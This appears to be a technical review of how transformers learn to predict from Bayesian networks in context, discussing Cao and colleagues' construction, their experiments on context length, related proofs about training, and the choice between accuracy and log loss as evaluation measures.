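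That answer is systematically bad on this table because changing one parent turns "A and B differ" into "A and B agree", so the closest partial matches always come from rows with the opposite tendency. Given enough of them, their average approaches 0.2 when the true probability is 0.8. The excess log loss is then 0.83 nats, compared with 0.19 for answering 0.5. If an experimenter draws each row of the table independently, as Cao and colleagues do, the Bayes predictor does not use these neighboring rows. Researchers can therefore use queries without an exact match to test whether a network has learned this circuit or something closer to Bayes.

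The fallback can fail too. With yes/no variables, the marker lowers the query column's score by 2s, the same amount an example loses for failing to match the query on two parents. If the closest examples mismatch on two parents, the query column ties with them. If they mismatch on three, the query column takes nearly all the weight, and the output is close to 0 because that column's target entries are 0. A stronger marker would prevent this.

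#### Other rules in the same architecture

The theorem covers every Bayesian network, including the fully connected one, so the same two layers can also carry out full-table counting. In the four-variable example, this raises the stated limit on the graph matrix's norm only from 3.5 to 4. With a graph that has no arrows, the layers can compute the marginal predictor. The theorem shows that the careful rule is possible, but it is not a reason to expect that rule rather than full-table counting or the marginal predictor.

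It also doesn't cover contexts that each have a different graph, because these weights store only one. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context* that another two-layer construction can perform Bayesian model averaging on sequences with randomly drawn dependencies.

Unlike the construction, the networks that Cao and colleagues trained have six layers with eight attention heads (parallel attention operations) each, and they pass the readout through a softmax, the same exponentiate-and-divide step that attention uses. The inputs to a softmax should be log-odds. Given the frequencies 1/3 and 2/3 directly, it would return 0.58 instead of 0.67 for the second, so a trained network has to rescale the average before the output. The paper also reports tests with fewer layers and heads.

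### What researchers have proved about training

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and they leave a proof about training to future work. Existing proofs about training mostly concern sequences, which need a slightly different circuit. Each column in the Bayesian network task contains a whole record, but in a sequence each value has its own position, so one attention layer must gather the relevant earlier values before another can compare them. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers with one head each can do this when each symbol depends on any fixed number of preceding ones. The first layer combines the recent symbols into one vector, weighting them by powers of three so that different histories remain distinguishable. But the paper's proof about gradient descent covers only dependence on a single previous symbol.

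#### One parent

The earlier proof by Nichani and colleagues covers graphs with at most one parent per position and a single transition table for all positions. In its setup, only two blocks of weights are trained, one after the other. At the start, each position attends equally to all earlier positions. The first block then receives a training signal for every possible link.

For a link to the true parent, this signal is the chi-squared mutual information between the two symbols. This is the joint probability of each pair of values divided by the product of their separate probabilities, averaged over the joint distribution, minus 1. It is zero for independent symbols. No other position can have a stronger signal than the parent, because any information it carries about the symbol has to pass along the graph. For example, if each symbol in a chain of zeros and ones copies its parent with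 probability 0.8, the signal is 0.36 for the parent and 0.216 for the grandparent. The parent's weight therefore grows fastest and stays largest, until it has nearly all the attention. Training the second block then sharpens the comparison of values, as a larger s does in the construction above.

In long sequences, the trained model comes close to the true probabilities. Nichani and colleagues prove that this also holds for transition tables unlike those in training, as long as none of their probabilities is too close to zero. This is good evidence that a model can learn a procedure in training, not just memorize tables. The proof applies only to a simplified model and to graphs where examining one pair of positions at a time is enough.

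A signal based on pairs may not be enough when there are several parents. In the running example, it would be zero for both A and B, since they matter only jointly. Training must also divide the parents among the attention heads. Nichani and colleagues constructed a network with one head per parent, and the networks they trained on graphs with two or three parents converged to that pattern. They could not prove that training leads to it, because a proof would have to show how heads that start out alike come to attend to different parents.

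#### Several parents at fixed distances

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) extended the proof in *Unveiling Induction Heads* to sequences in which each symbol depends on several earlier ones, its parents, at fixed distances. In their transformer, the first attention layer copies earlier symbols to the current position, a feed-forward layer selects a subset of them, and the second attention layer averages over earlier positions where that subset had the same values. The feed-forward layer has a separate adjustable coefficient for every subset up to a chosen size, so it can detect parents that matter only in combination.

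The proof covers training these parts in three stages. First, the coefficient of one subset outgrows all the others exponentially fast. Next, the copying heads settle on the positions in that subset, and then the second attention layer becomes sharper. To avoid the problem of identical heads, the proof assumes that each head starts with a bias toward a different position. Chen and colleagues report similar convergence in simulations that trained all the parts at once.

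The winning subset is not always the set of parents. If all combinations of earlier values are equally common, the winner is the subset with the highest value of

chi-squared information about the next symbol / d^(size of the subset).

The denominator penalizes large subsets because exact matches on them are rare. In the running example, the criterion gives 0.36/4 = 0.09 for A and B together, 0 for either alone, and 0.36/8 = 0.045 for all three coins, so it selects the true parents. Now suppose that D is 1 with probability 0.2 if A and B are both 0, 0.4 if only B is 1, 0.6 if only A is 1, and 0.8 if both are 1. The pair scores 0.20/4 = 0.05, but A alone scores 0.16/2 = 0.08, so a network that follows this criterion ignores B. As the context grows, its predictions approach 0.3 when A is 0 and 0.7 when A is 1, and its loss stays about 0.024 nats higher than if it used both parents.

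Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may select only some of the parents, or even other informative positions. They show that it must select exactly the parents when there is only one parent, or when the designer restricts the choice to subsets of the right size. A proof that training converges therefore does not guarantee that it converges to graph-based counting, because the result can lie between that rule and an independence shortcut.

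Their trained model also handles missing matches differently. An earlier position scores only if the whole selected subset agrees. If no position scores, all scores are equal and the model outputs the average of the context. With only examples 4, 5 and 6 left in the table, this rule would give D = 1 a probability of 1/3. The construction of Cao and colleagues gives almost 0, and the Bayes predictor with a uniform prior gives 0.5. The three predictors can therefore differ widely when nothing matches, even though they agree when matches are plentiful.

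#### General graphs

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*, prove that gradient ascent on a single attention layer can recover the whole of a general graph with several parents per node. If every head maximizes ordinary mutual information, all of them converge on the same, most informative parent, which the paper calls "head collapse". To prevent this, they give each head its own objective, built from the relationship between a node and one particular parent.

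This objective replaces the usual training loss, and computing it requires good estimates of those relationships beforehand. The proof also assumes that each parent, taken alone, has a different relationship with the child. The running example violates this assumption because A and B each look unrelated to D. The trained layer only identifies the graph and does not estimate probabilities from a context.

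None of these proofs covers the setting of Theorem 4.1, in which the examples are separate columns, each variable has its own table and may depend jointly on several parents, and the network trains on ordinary prediction loss. So far, only experiments can test whether training finds the construction in that setting.

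## Training at one context length and testing at others

Cao and colleagues trained transformers on contexts of 100 examples and tested them on contexts of 5 to 100. Graph-based and full-table counting give nearly the same answers in long contexts, so a network that does well with 100 examples could be using either. The two rules give different answers in shorter contexts, which the network did not see in training.

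### The procedure

The main experiment uses only binary variables and three kinds of graph. In the chain, each variable depends on the one before it. In the tree, each variable has at most one parent, and in the "general graph" some have two. For each structure, Cao and colleagues generated 50,000 random sets of tables, with every entry between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 0.7 and 0.85. These ranges avoid entries near 0.5, where guessing would be almost as good as knowing the table, and entries near 0 or 1, where one variable would practically determine another.

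They trained a separate six-layer, eight-head transformer for each structure. A training case takes four steps:

1. Pick at random the variable to predict.
2. Pick one of the 50,000 sets of tables and sample 101 records from it, up to and including that variable.
3. Blank out the variable in the last record, which becomes the query, and keep the true value as the label.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the network's log loss on the label.

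Each update used 64 such contexts. Training ran for 10,000 updates on the chain, 3,000 on the tree and 2,000 on the general graph, or 640,000, 192,000 and 128,000 contexts respectively, though the paper also states totals a tenth of that size. These runs are short compared with those of D'Angelo and colleagues, who trained their two-layer transformers for a million updates of 32 sequences each.

Training began with only the first two variables and added another each time the loss fell to a set threshold. Variables were added in the graph's numbering order, so none appeared before its parents. Cao and colleagues intended this curriculum to help the network learn the whole structure. In the general graph, it also changes which rule is good enough at each stage. Variables 0 and 1 have no parents, so the marginal predictor is enough at first. Variable 2 depends on both of them, so matching on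 everything earlier works well. Leaving out an earlier variable first helps when variable 3 is added. None of the paper's ablations (repeat runs with one feature changed) removes the curriculum, so its contribution is unknown.

For testing, Cao and colleagues generated one new set of tables per structure. At each context length, they sampled 1,500 queries, each with its own examples, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. They counted the outcome with the higher predicted probability as the network's answer and reported accuracy separately for selected variables. They compared the network's accuracy with that of graph-based counting, full-table counting and someone who knows the true tables.

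### Which variables separate the two counting rules

The two counting rules give the same counts for variables 0 and 2 of the general graph, because neither has a predecessor that is not its parent. Variable 3 is the one that distinguishes the rules. It has three predecessors but only two parents, one of which is variable 2, so graph-based counting divides the examples among four rows and full-table counting divides them among eight. The remaining predecessor is a parent of variable 2, so it plays the same role as the gas purchase in the credit-card example.

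The chain separates the two counting rules more widely. Counting from 0, each variable *k* after the first has two rows under graph-based counting and 2^*k* under full-table counting. The rules agree on variables 0 and 1, but by variable 5 they give 2 and 32 rows. For a variable with seven predecessors and table entries at the middle of the bands, a query matches on average about 5 of 100 examples on all seven predecessors and at least 50 on the parent alone. The tree lies in between. Its variable 4 has one parent and four predecessors, so it has 2 rows under graph-based counting and 16 under full-table counting.

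### What the trained networks did

Full-table counting also did well where it coincides with graph-based counting. On variable 3 and the later variables of the chain, the transformer needed fewer examples than full-table counting to reach a given accuracy, and its accuracy approached that of graph-based counting as N_test grew. With very few examples, it was sometimes more accurate than both rules.

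The chain results are good evidence against full-table counting, because a network that matched on every earlier variable would have very little data for the last variables, even with 100 examples. The evidence from variable 3 is weaker because the competing methods differ by only a factor of two in the number of rows.

Almost any rule that averages over examples would become more accurate with longer contexts, so such improvement is not evidence for any particular rule. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) derives the error of a simplified transformer with linear attention on regression tasks. That error never increases as the test context grows, whatever the context length in training. Evidence for a particular rule therefore comes mainly from comparing it with rival rules.

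#### Depth, heads and three-valued variables

Cao and colleagues repeated the general-graph experiment with one, two and six layers, keeping eight heads, and averaged the results over five runs. All three networks behaved similarly, though the two-layer one did somewhat worse and varied more between runs. A second layer can pass its input through unchanged, so the two-layer network probably did worse because training was unreliable, not because of a limit on what two layers can compute.

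A single layer succeeds even though the theorem uses two. The theorem's construction uses only the feed-forward part of its first layer and only the attention of its second. The paper seems to describe trained layers that apply the feed-forward part before attention, so one such layer contains everything the construction needs.

With six layers, reducing the number of heads from eight to four, two or one also made little difference, even on variable 3. One head is enough here because each column holds a complete record, whereas the sequence networks of Nichani and colleagues used one head per parent. Neither series tested the smallest network that could work, because the one-layer network had eight heads and the one-head network had six layers.

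The last check used a tree of seven variables, each with three possible values. The order of the predictors was the same as in the binary case, both by accuracy and by F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The F1 score adds little here because both measures depend only on which outcome a predictor ranks first. No variable in a tree has two parents, so the check does not show whether the network can combine information from two parents that each have three values.

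### What the shortest contexts show about a prior

The transformer leads in short contexts partly because the counting rules it is compared with make no prediction when no example matches the query. Cao and colleagues, who devised the comparison, attribute the lead to a learned prior.

The table shows how much this matters for variable D of the running example, giving expected accuracy under two conventions. In the first, a coin toss decides cases where a rule has no matching example, and in the second, those cases count as errors. Under both, a coin toss breaks ties between outcomes, and the best possible accuracy is 80%.

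| N_test | Graph-based, coin toss | Graph-based, error | Full-table, coin toss | Full-table, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.3% | 52.5% | 58.9% | 33.2% |
| 10 | 69.9% | 67.1% | 64.0% | 50.8% |
| 20 | 75.1% | 75.0% | 69.7% | 66.2% |
| 100 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 79.2% | 79.2% |

With five examples, the convention alone lowers the score of graph-based counting by 12 points and that of full-table counting by 26. The effect on variable 3 of the general graph would be somewhat smaller, since its rows are not equally common. With table entries at the middle of the bands, no example matches the query on that variable's parents in about 18% of five-example contexts, and no example matches it on all predecessors in about 32%.

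Beating a rule that makes no prediction is not yet evidence of a prior, because a coin toss can do that without any knowledge of the tables. Accuracy could not reveal the prior in this experiment, since the two bands are mirror images around 0.5 and each row of a table is independent of the others. The Bayes predictor with the true graph therefore always favors the more frequent outcome among the matching examples, and it gives 0.5 when there are none. Its expected accuracy is exactly that of graph-based counting with a coin toss.

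The prior affects the probabilities. After one matching example with outcome 1, maximum likelihood gives outcome 1 a probability of 1.0, while the Bayes predictor gives it 0.655. Both rank outcome 1 first, so they have the same accuracy. An experiment that recorded these probabilities could show whether the network had learned the bands.

### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy scores a predicted probability of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99 if both favor the same outcome. *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks* (2024) describes accuracy as a proper but not strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that the true distribution gets the best expected score but other distributions can also get it. Log loss is strictly proper, so only the true distribution gets the best expected score, as *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*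 (2025) explains.

Accuracy and log loss can rank two models in opposite orders. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares decision trees with random forests, which average many trees. On one dataset, the single tree had better accuracy, but its log loss was 3.0035, against 0.3350 for the forest, because log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Graph-based counting also makes confident mistakes in short contexts.

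Cao and colleagues trained on log loss and plotted it for the transformer during training, but they compared the transformer with the counting rules by accuracy. Comparing them by log loss would first require smoothing the counts, for example with the add-one rule. D'Angelo and colleagues scored predictors by their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, which amounts to excess log loss. On sequences where each symbol depends on the previous two, exact counting did clearly worse than the Bayes predictor in short contexts, and the trained transformers came close to the Bayes predictor.

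Excess log loss measures how good a prediction is, but two different rules can be equally good on average. To identify which rule the network follows, one can measure the total variation distance between its prediction and each rule's prediction on each query. In the running example with 100 examples, about 25 match the query on both parents, and about half of those also match on C. The two counting rules then give probabilities that typically differ by about 0.06. If the network were much closer to one of them on individual queries, its rule would be easy to identify. Cao and colleagues define this distance for their theorem but do not report it in their experiments.

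#### The best attainable score

The paper gives about 0.75 as a rough estimate of near-optimal accuracy. Under the stated distribution, the better outcome in any row has a probability between 0.7 and 0.85, so the best achievable accuracy averages 0.775. The difference of 2.5 percentage points is more than three times the gap between the two counting rules at 100 examples in the running example, so a network at 0.75 could still be making a substantial error. The lowest achievable log loss is about 0.53 nats, compared with 0.69 for always answering 0.5.

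#### Confidence in shorter contexts

Changing the context length can also distort a network's probabilities without reducing its accuracy. In *Universal priors*, Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that estimate the hidden rates behind a list of counts. Attention without position information works with averages, so repeating the whole list leaves each item's output unchanged. The output can depend on the fraction of items that have some property, but not on the number of items. If the network has learned Bayesian inference for lists of length *n*, it treats a longer list as if it contained only *n* items' worth of evidence. In their tests, the outputs most closely matched this discounted posterior, and the error stopped falling once lists were much longer than in training.

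Cannella and colleagues consider lists longer than those in training. If their reasoning also holds for shorter lists, a network trained on 100 examples and tested on 5 would count each example twenty times. One match with outcome 1 would then lead to a prediction of about 0.81 where the Bayes predictor gives 0.655, which adds about 0.07 nats to the expected loss in such cases. Accuracy would not change. The transformers of Cao and colleagues could in principle avoid this mistake, because the marked query column makes up a larger share of a short grid and so reveals its length. But when every training context has 100 examples, learning to use this information would not reduce their training loss. Comparing their log loss with the Bayes predictor's at each N_test would show whether they are overconfident.

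### The missing rivals

The comparison does not include a shortcut that assumes independence, such as naive Bayes. With fair-coin parents, mid-band entries and a long context, naive Bayes ranks the outcomes correctly in every row for 14 of the 16 patterns of high and low entries possible with two parents. It fails only on the two patterns where the entries depend solely on whether the parents agree. For a randomly drawn table, there is therefore a seven in eight chance that long-context accuracy cannot distinguish naive Bayes from graph-based counting.

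The marginal predictor, which ignores a variable's parents, is optimal on variables 0 and 1 of the general graph. On variables 2 and 3, it would be right about two thirds of the time in long contexts, averaged over random tables with mid-band entries. Its average accuracy over all four variables is about 72%, only three percentage points below the level that the paper describes as near optimal. Results for single variables are therefore more informative than the overall accuracy curves, and the marginal predictor should appear beside them as a baseline.

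When a variable has one parent, as in the chain and the tree, its two table entries have an even chance of lying in the same band. If they do, the better prediction is the same for both values of the parent, so a rule that ignores the parent reaches the best possible accuracy. If the transformer succeeded on such a variable, that would show that it hadn't wasted examples on irrelevant predecessors, but not that it had used the parent.

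The network isn't compared with a Bayes predictor either. This matters little for accuracy, because graph-based counting would be equivalent to the Bayes predictor on that measure if it tossed a coin when there were no matches. But the Bayes predictor is the most important reference for log loss, because a network that beats smoothed counting may still be far from the best predictor for the tables it was trained on.

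### One random network per structure

All test queries for a structure come from one set of randomly drawn tables. Ten runs of 1,500 queries reduce the sampling noise in an accuracy figure to about a third of a percentage point, if the runs use separate samples, but they don't reduce the variation due to which tables were drawn. Depending on the draw, the best possible accuracy on a variable without parents can be anywhere from 70% to 85%, and a variable's parents may or may not matter.

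Testing on a single set of tables also changes what a comparison with the Bayes predictor means. Feder and Urbanke distinguish tests that draw new parameters from the training distribution from tests that fix some of them. When the parameters are drawn anew, no predictor can have a lower expected loss than the Bayes predictor. When some are fixed, another predictor can do better because its errors happen to suit that case. To reduce noise, Feder and Urbanke score both predictors on the same test sequences and average the differences. The same method applies to Bayesian networks, where it means drawing several hundred new sets of tables and reporting the differences separately for each pattern.

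A network that recalled training tables with the right pattern of high and low entries and averaged them would also do well on new tables from the same bands. Variables 0 to 3 of the general graph have ten table entries in total, so there are 1,024 possible patterns, and the 50,000 training sets cover each one about 49 times. Ruling out recall requires tables that differ more from those in training.

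Results can also vary between trained networks. Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 networks, 15 seeds for each of three held-out cases, and used all of them in every analysis. However, they saved each network when it was closest to the exact Bayesian answers on validation data, which favors agreement with Bayes. Cao and colleagues saved the version with the lowest training loss, which does not depend on any of the rival explanations.

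### Queries without an exact match

Cases where counting fails are among the most useful for identifying a network's rule, provided they are scored separately. In the running example with ten examples, about 21% of queries match at least one example on both parents but none on all three predecessors. Full-table counting has no evidence for these queries and can only guess, while graph-based counting is right about 69% of the time. Even accuracy would separate the two rules on this subset, where they differ by 19 points, compared with 6 on the full test.

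A further 6% of queries have no match even on the parents, and the Bayes predictor gives 0.5 for them. No predictor can exceed 50% accuracy on these queries over many tables, so a model that appears to do so on one test network has done so by chance. The informative measurement is how far the model's probabilities are from 0.5.

Feder and Urbanke ran a test of this kind on sequences by examining predictions made right after a symbol first appeared. When the rows of the transition table shared no unknown structure, their transformer gained less than 0.0005 bits over a uniform guess, as the Bayes predictor would. When all rows shared an unknown tendency toward certain symbols, the other rows were informative, and the gain was 0.793 bits in one setting. The larger networks trained on the second source stayed within 0.015 bits of the Bayes predictor in every condition tested.

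Transformers trained on Bayesian networks may not do as well. D'Angelo and colleagues found that when there is no exact match, a transformer can attend to a neutral token at the start of the sequence, which moves its prediction toward uniform. Without that token, their transformers spread attention over partial matches. Cao and colleagues' grids have no neutral column, so a transformer trained on them may also rely on partial matches and make the systematic errors described earlier.

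## Changing the number of examples used in training

In long contexts, graph-based counting has almost no advantage over full-table counting, so a network trained on them might have learned to match on every earlier variable. Cao and colleagues raise this doubt about their own main experiment, so they trained more networks with N_train set to 5, 10, 200 and 400 instead of 100, and tested each at a range of context lengths.

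The outcome was nearly the opposite of what the doubt suggests. The networks trained on long contexts followed graph-based counting, but those trained on short contexts did not, even though knowing the graph saves more examples when contexts are short.

### What the networks did

On the general graph, the networks trained with 200 or 400 examples were more than 70% accurate on test contexts of 20 and 50 examples, while those trained with 5 or 10 stayed below 70%. At all four training lengths, the networks predicted variables 0 and 2 well. They differed on variable 3, which separates the two counting rules. The networks trained with 5 or 10 examples predicted it poorly, and in long test contexts they were less accurate than even full-table counting.

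Both counting rules approach the best possible accuracy in long contexts, so a network using either rule would too. The short-context networks did not, so they must lack something that both rules have, such as the use of one of the parents. With mid-band entries, a rule that ignores both parents levels off at about 65% on variable 3, against 77% for the counting rules. The plot does not include such a rule, so we cannot tell from the curves whether the networks were using it.

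On the tree, 10 training examples were enough, but 5 were not. Cao and colleagues explain that variable 4 of the tree has one parent, while some variables in the general graph have two, and 10 examples are too few to fill in the larger tables that two parents require.

Two reported differences between training and test accuracy are weaker evidence of a problem than they seem. Accuracy was lower on training contexts than on test contexts when N_train was small, and higher when N_train was large. The paper attributes this to short contexts having too few examples to recover the probabilities. But any good predictor would show the same pattern, because the test contexts had 20 or 50 examples, more than the short training contexts and fewer than the long ones.

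The 70% mark should also be compared with the best achievable accuracy, which depends on the number of examples. With mid-band entries, the Bayes predictor averages about 69% over the four variables with 5 examples, 72% with 10 and 75% with 20. A network trained with 5 examples could therefore hardly have exceeded 70% on its own training contexts, however well it learned. On the longer test contexts, its score below 70% fell short of the Bayes predictor's, by five points or more if the test tables were typical.

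### Why long contexts can still teach the graph

The table shows how much training rewards each rule, measured as the reduction in expected log loss on variable 3, in nats. The entries are again mid-band, and the results are averaged over random tables. Each rival rule makes the best Bayesian estimate of its probabilities from the counts it uses.

| N_train | Gain from using the graph instead of the full table | Gain from using the parents instead of ignoring them |
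|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 0.004 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

The near-zero gain at 400 examples in the middle column is a reason for doubt only if the network starts from full-table counting, which it probably doesn't. An untrained attention layer gives all examples about the same weight, so it effectively reports the overall frequency. The network then has to learn to match on each variable, and it does so because matching lowers the loss. Matching on the parents lowers it a lot, but once the network matches on both, also matching on the remaining predecessor lowers it no further. The gain in the right-hand column would therefore drive the learning, and that gain is largest in long contexts. This is an inference from the set-up, though it agrees with the criterion that Chen and colleagues derived for sequences.

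The irrelevant predecessor of variable 3 is a parent of variable 2, so it carries some information about variable 3 until the network matches on variable 2. A network might start matching on this predecessor early in training and then, at N_train = 400, gain only 0.001 nats by stopping. Cao and colleagues suggest that the curriculum may have helped their network avoid this. Training several networks at N_train = 400 with and without the curriculum, then flipping the irrelevant predecessor in queries with 10 to 20 examples, would show how often the extra match persists.

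### Why short contexts might fail

The most useful control before any retraining is to test the network at its own training length and compare its log loss with that of the Bayes predictor. On variable 3 with five examples, the Bayes predictor has a loss of about 0.63 nats, and the best rule that ignores the parents has about 0.67. A network that reaches 0.63 has learned what it could from its training, so any failure in longer contexts is a failure to extrapolate, whereas a network at 0.67 never learned to use the parents. Cao and colleagues report accuracy for these runs rather than this comparison, but they describe the short-context networks as converging poorly, which suggests that at least part of the problem arose in training.

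#### Noise

Noise in small contexts does not change which predictor has the lowest expected loss. Even with five examples, it is the Bayes predictor with the true graph. Cao and colleagues propose that small contexts are too noisy to approximate the true probabilities, but the noise slows the search for this predictor without preventing it. An advantage of δ nats per context stands out from the random variation in the loss after a number of contexts roughly proportional to 1/δ. By this rule, a network with N_train = 5 needs about two and a half times as many contexts as one with N_train = 400 to learn that the parents of variable 3 matter.

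Variable 2 is harder to reconcile with this explanation. It also has two parents, and with five examples the Bayes predictor is right about 65% of the time on variable 2 and 64% on variable 3. If noise in the tables were the only cause, we would expect failure on both variables. The results might differ because the one set of test tables happened to make variable 2 easy, for instance if the same outcome was more likely in most of its rows. Testing on several hundred new sets of tables would settle that. If the test tables don't explain the difference, the cause must be something that distinguishes variable 3. The two candidates are its irrelevant predecessor and its position at the end of the curriculum.

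#### A stalled curriculum

The curriculum adds the next variable when the loss reaches a threshold. Short contexts make that threshold harder to reach, so the networks that used them may never have been trained on variable 3. This too is an inference from the described set-up, since the paper doesn't give the threshold or the step at which each variable was added.

If all runs used the same loss threshold, a permanent stall can explain the failure at N_train = 5 but not the one at N_train = 10, unless the N_train = 10 network was still well short of its optimum. With only variables 0 and 1 in play, the lowest possible loss is about 0.575 nats for N_train = 5 and 0.547 for N_train = 10. Adding variable 2 raises these losses to 0.592 and 0.563. The N_train = 5 network did well on variable 2, so it must have passed the first stage, which means the threshold was at least 0.575. The N_train =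 10 network could therefore have met the threshold with three variables and moved on to variable 3.

The average loss over a batch of 64 contexts varies by about 0.06 nats between batches, which is more than any of these differences. If the rule used the loss on single batches, a network would soon have passed the threshold by chance, so a stall is plausible only if the rule used a smoothed loss. Recording when each variable enters would be easy, and a run with all four variables present from the start would remove the problem.

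#### Too few updates

Even without a stall, variable 3 gets the least training time because it is introduced last. The general-graph networks had 2,000 updates in total, assuming the additional runs followed the main experiment's schedule. The tree networks had 3,000, so the tree's success at N_train = 10 may be due as much to longer training as to its single-parent structure.

Sharpening is the last stage of training in the proof by Chen and colleagues, so a run that ends too early could leave the matching too soft. If two parents each have their more common value 77.5% of the time, and *s*, the sharpness constant of the two-layer construction, is 1, the many examples from the most common row outweigh the exact matches for a query from one of the rarer rows. Averaged over random tables, accuracy then levels off at about 67%, however long the context, while full-table counting with sharp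 matching would keep improving to 77%. Cao and colleagues observed this pattern on variable 3, and variable 2 could have avoided it by having longer to sharpen.

Of the explanations considered here, this one fits the most facts, but nobody has tested it. The obvious control is to train for ten or twenty times as long and track the loss on each variable separately. A second control equalizes the total number of records seen. Over the same number of contexts, a network with N_train = 400 sees 67 times as many records as one with N_train = 5. To match the records seen at N_train = 100, the five-example network would need nearly 34,000 updates instead of 2,000. It would also get about 17 times as many labels, because each context has only one query, so success in this control alone would not show whether the network had needed more records or more labels.

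Longer training can increase test loss when there are few distinct training prompts. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), a network trained on few distinct prompts reaches a training error close to zero while its test loss rises. With more prompts, the test loss keeps falling. The 50,000 sets of tables in the Bayesian network experiments should be diverse enough to avoid this problem, but confirming it would require testing on new tables at the training length.

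#### Unfamiliar lengths

If a network is trained only on contexts of five examples, its training never includes counts as high as fifty. Based on Cannella and colleagues' result on repeated lists, suppose the network treats a longer context as only five examples' worth of evidence. If three in five examples match the query and 77.5% of those have outcome 1, the network would give outcome 1 a probability of about 0.71 however long the context, while the correct probability approaches 0.775 as examples are added. This error would add only about 0.01 nats of loss, and the network would still predict outcome 1 as more likely.

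Length could also have a more harmful effect, by changing what attention heads pass to later layers. The query column is one sixth of the grid with five examples and 1/101 of it with a hundred, so any head that spreads its weight evenly will pass on a different mixture from the one the later layers learned to work with. Training on contexts of mixed lengths, say from 5 to 400, would remove both effects. If a network trained this way, with enough short contexts, still failed on variable 3, unfamiliar lengths could not be the main cause.

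### What theory predicts for unequal lengths

A simpler problem shows exactly how the training length can remain in the weights. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, analyzed a single attention layer without the softmax. Each context contains N_train pairs (x, y), where y is a linear function of x with new coefficients w each time. They proved that training from a suitable starting point converges to the best weights for this architecture. If Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the trained layer predicts

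ŷ = xᵀ Γ⁻¹ (average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the test context) w,

with Γ = (1 + 1/N_train) Λ + (tr Λ / N_train) I,

where x is the query, I is the identity matrix and tr Λ is the sum of the input variances. As the test context grows, the average approaches Λ. To give the correct answer, Γ would also have to equal Λ, but it contains two terms that depend on N_train and that no number of test examples removes.

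For *d* independent inputs with variance 1, the prediction approaches N_train/(N_train + *d* + 1) times the correct value as the test context grows. With 20 inputs, this factor is 0.19 for N_train = 5, 0.32 for 10, 0.83 for 100 and 0.95 for 400. Shrinking the prediction makes sense at the training length, where the examples provide little information about the coefficients, but the shrinkage is built into the weights and becomes an error in a long test context.

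When the inputs have equal variances, this shrinkage doesn't affect predictions of whether y is positive, because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the sign. When the variances differ, the sign can change because the less variable input counts for too little. For example, with two independent inputs of variance 1 and 0.1 and N_train = 5, the layer keeps 70% of the first input's effect and 29% of the second's. Something similar could happen to the rare rows of a probability table, although no proof covers that case.

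Longer test contexts still help in this kind of model, because the test length enters the error formula in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* only through a noise term that shrinks as the context grows. However, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, found that longer training contexts can raise or lower the error when the number of training contexts is limited. A likely reason is that the noise in short contexts acts as regularization, which keeps the weights from fitting chance patterns in the training set. In the same analysis, the layer needs the number of examples per context to grow in proportion to the number of inputs *d*, and the number of contexts in proportion to *d*², because it has about *d*² weights to learn.

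The softmax makes less difference than one might expect. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) proves, for the same regression task, that softmax attention trained on long enough prompts gets arbitrarily close to the solution for infinitely long ones. On this theory, N_train = 400 is a safer choice than N_train = 5 for learning a rule that works at every length.

All of this assumes that the examples in a context belong to one task. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) considers contexts that mix several tasks, where additional examples from dissimilar tasks can mislead the model. The Bayesian network experiments avoid this problem because each context uses a single set of tables.

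### Evidence from other experiments

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, ask how long training inputs must be before the rule can be inferred from them. One of their tasks is to detect whether a word contains every letter of a 15-letter alphabet. The answer is "no" for every word with fewer than 15 letters, so a network trained only on such words cannot distinguish the real rule from "always no", however many it is given. About three in a million random 15-letter words contain the whole alphabet, compared with nearly half of random 45-letter words, so tripling the length can replace a very large number of additional words.

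Their experiments support this. They varied the number and length of the training words and tested on words five times as long. Longer training words often reduced the number needed by a large factor, but the benefit leveled off once most words were informative. However, they kept only networks with perfect training accuracy, which the short-context networks of Cao and colleagues may not have reached.

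With Bayesian networks, as in the alphabet task, short contexts make it harder to see some of the value of using the parents. But long contexts make it harder to distinguish using the graph from using the full table, a difference with no counterpart in the alphabet task. No single training length makes all the competing methods easy to tell apart, which is a second reason to mix lengths.

Two papers report that training for too long at one context length can hurt a network's performance on longer inputs. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 400 million parameters on 2,000-token contexts and tested them on 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. With weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights toward zero, performance on the longer inputs peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 updates and then declined. Without it, performance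 on a retrieval benchmark peaked 55% higher, at about 44,000 updates, but fell to almost half that peak by the end of training. Dropout, which switches off random activations during training, greatly reduced the decline. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) describes a similar effect in recurrent networks, which process their input one item at a time. These networks failed beyond the training length if the training contexts were too short, and one trained on 1,024-token contexts also failed if training went on too long.

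Cao and colleagues also used weight decay, but 2,000 updates is far too few for a direct comparison. Their examples also have no positions, so a longer context cannot introduce unfamiliar positions, a common cause of failure in language models. Still, longer training could help a network learn variable 3 at N_test = 5 and hurt it at N_test = 100. Anyone who tries this control should measure both effects and repeat the control without weight decay.

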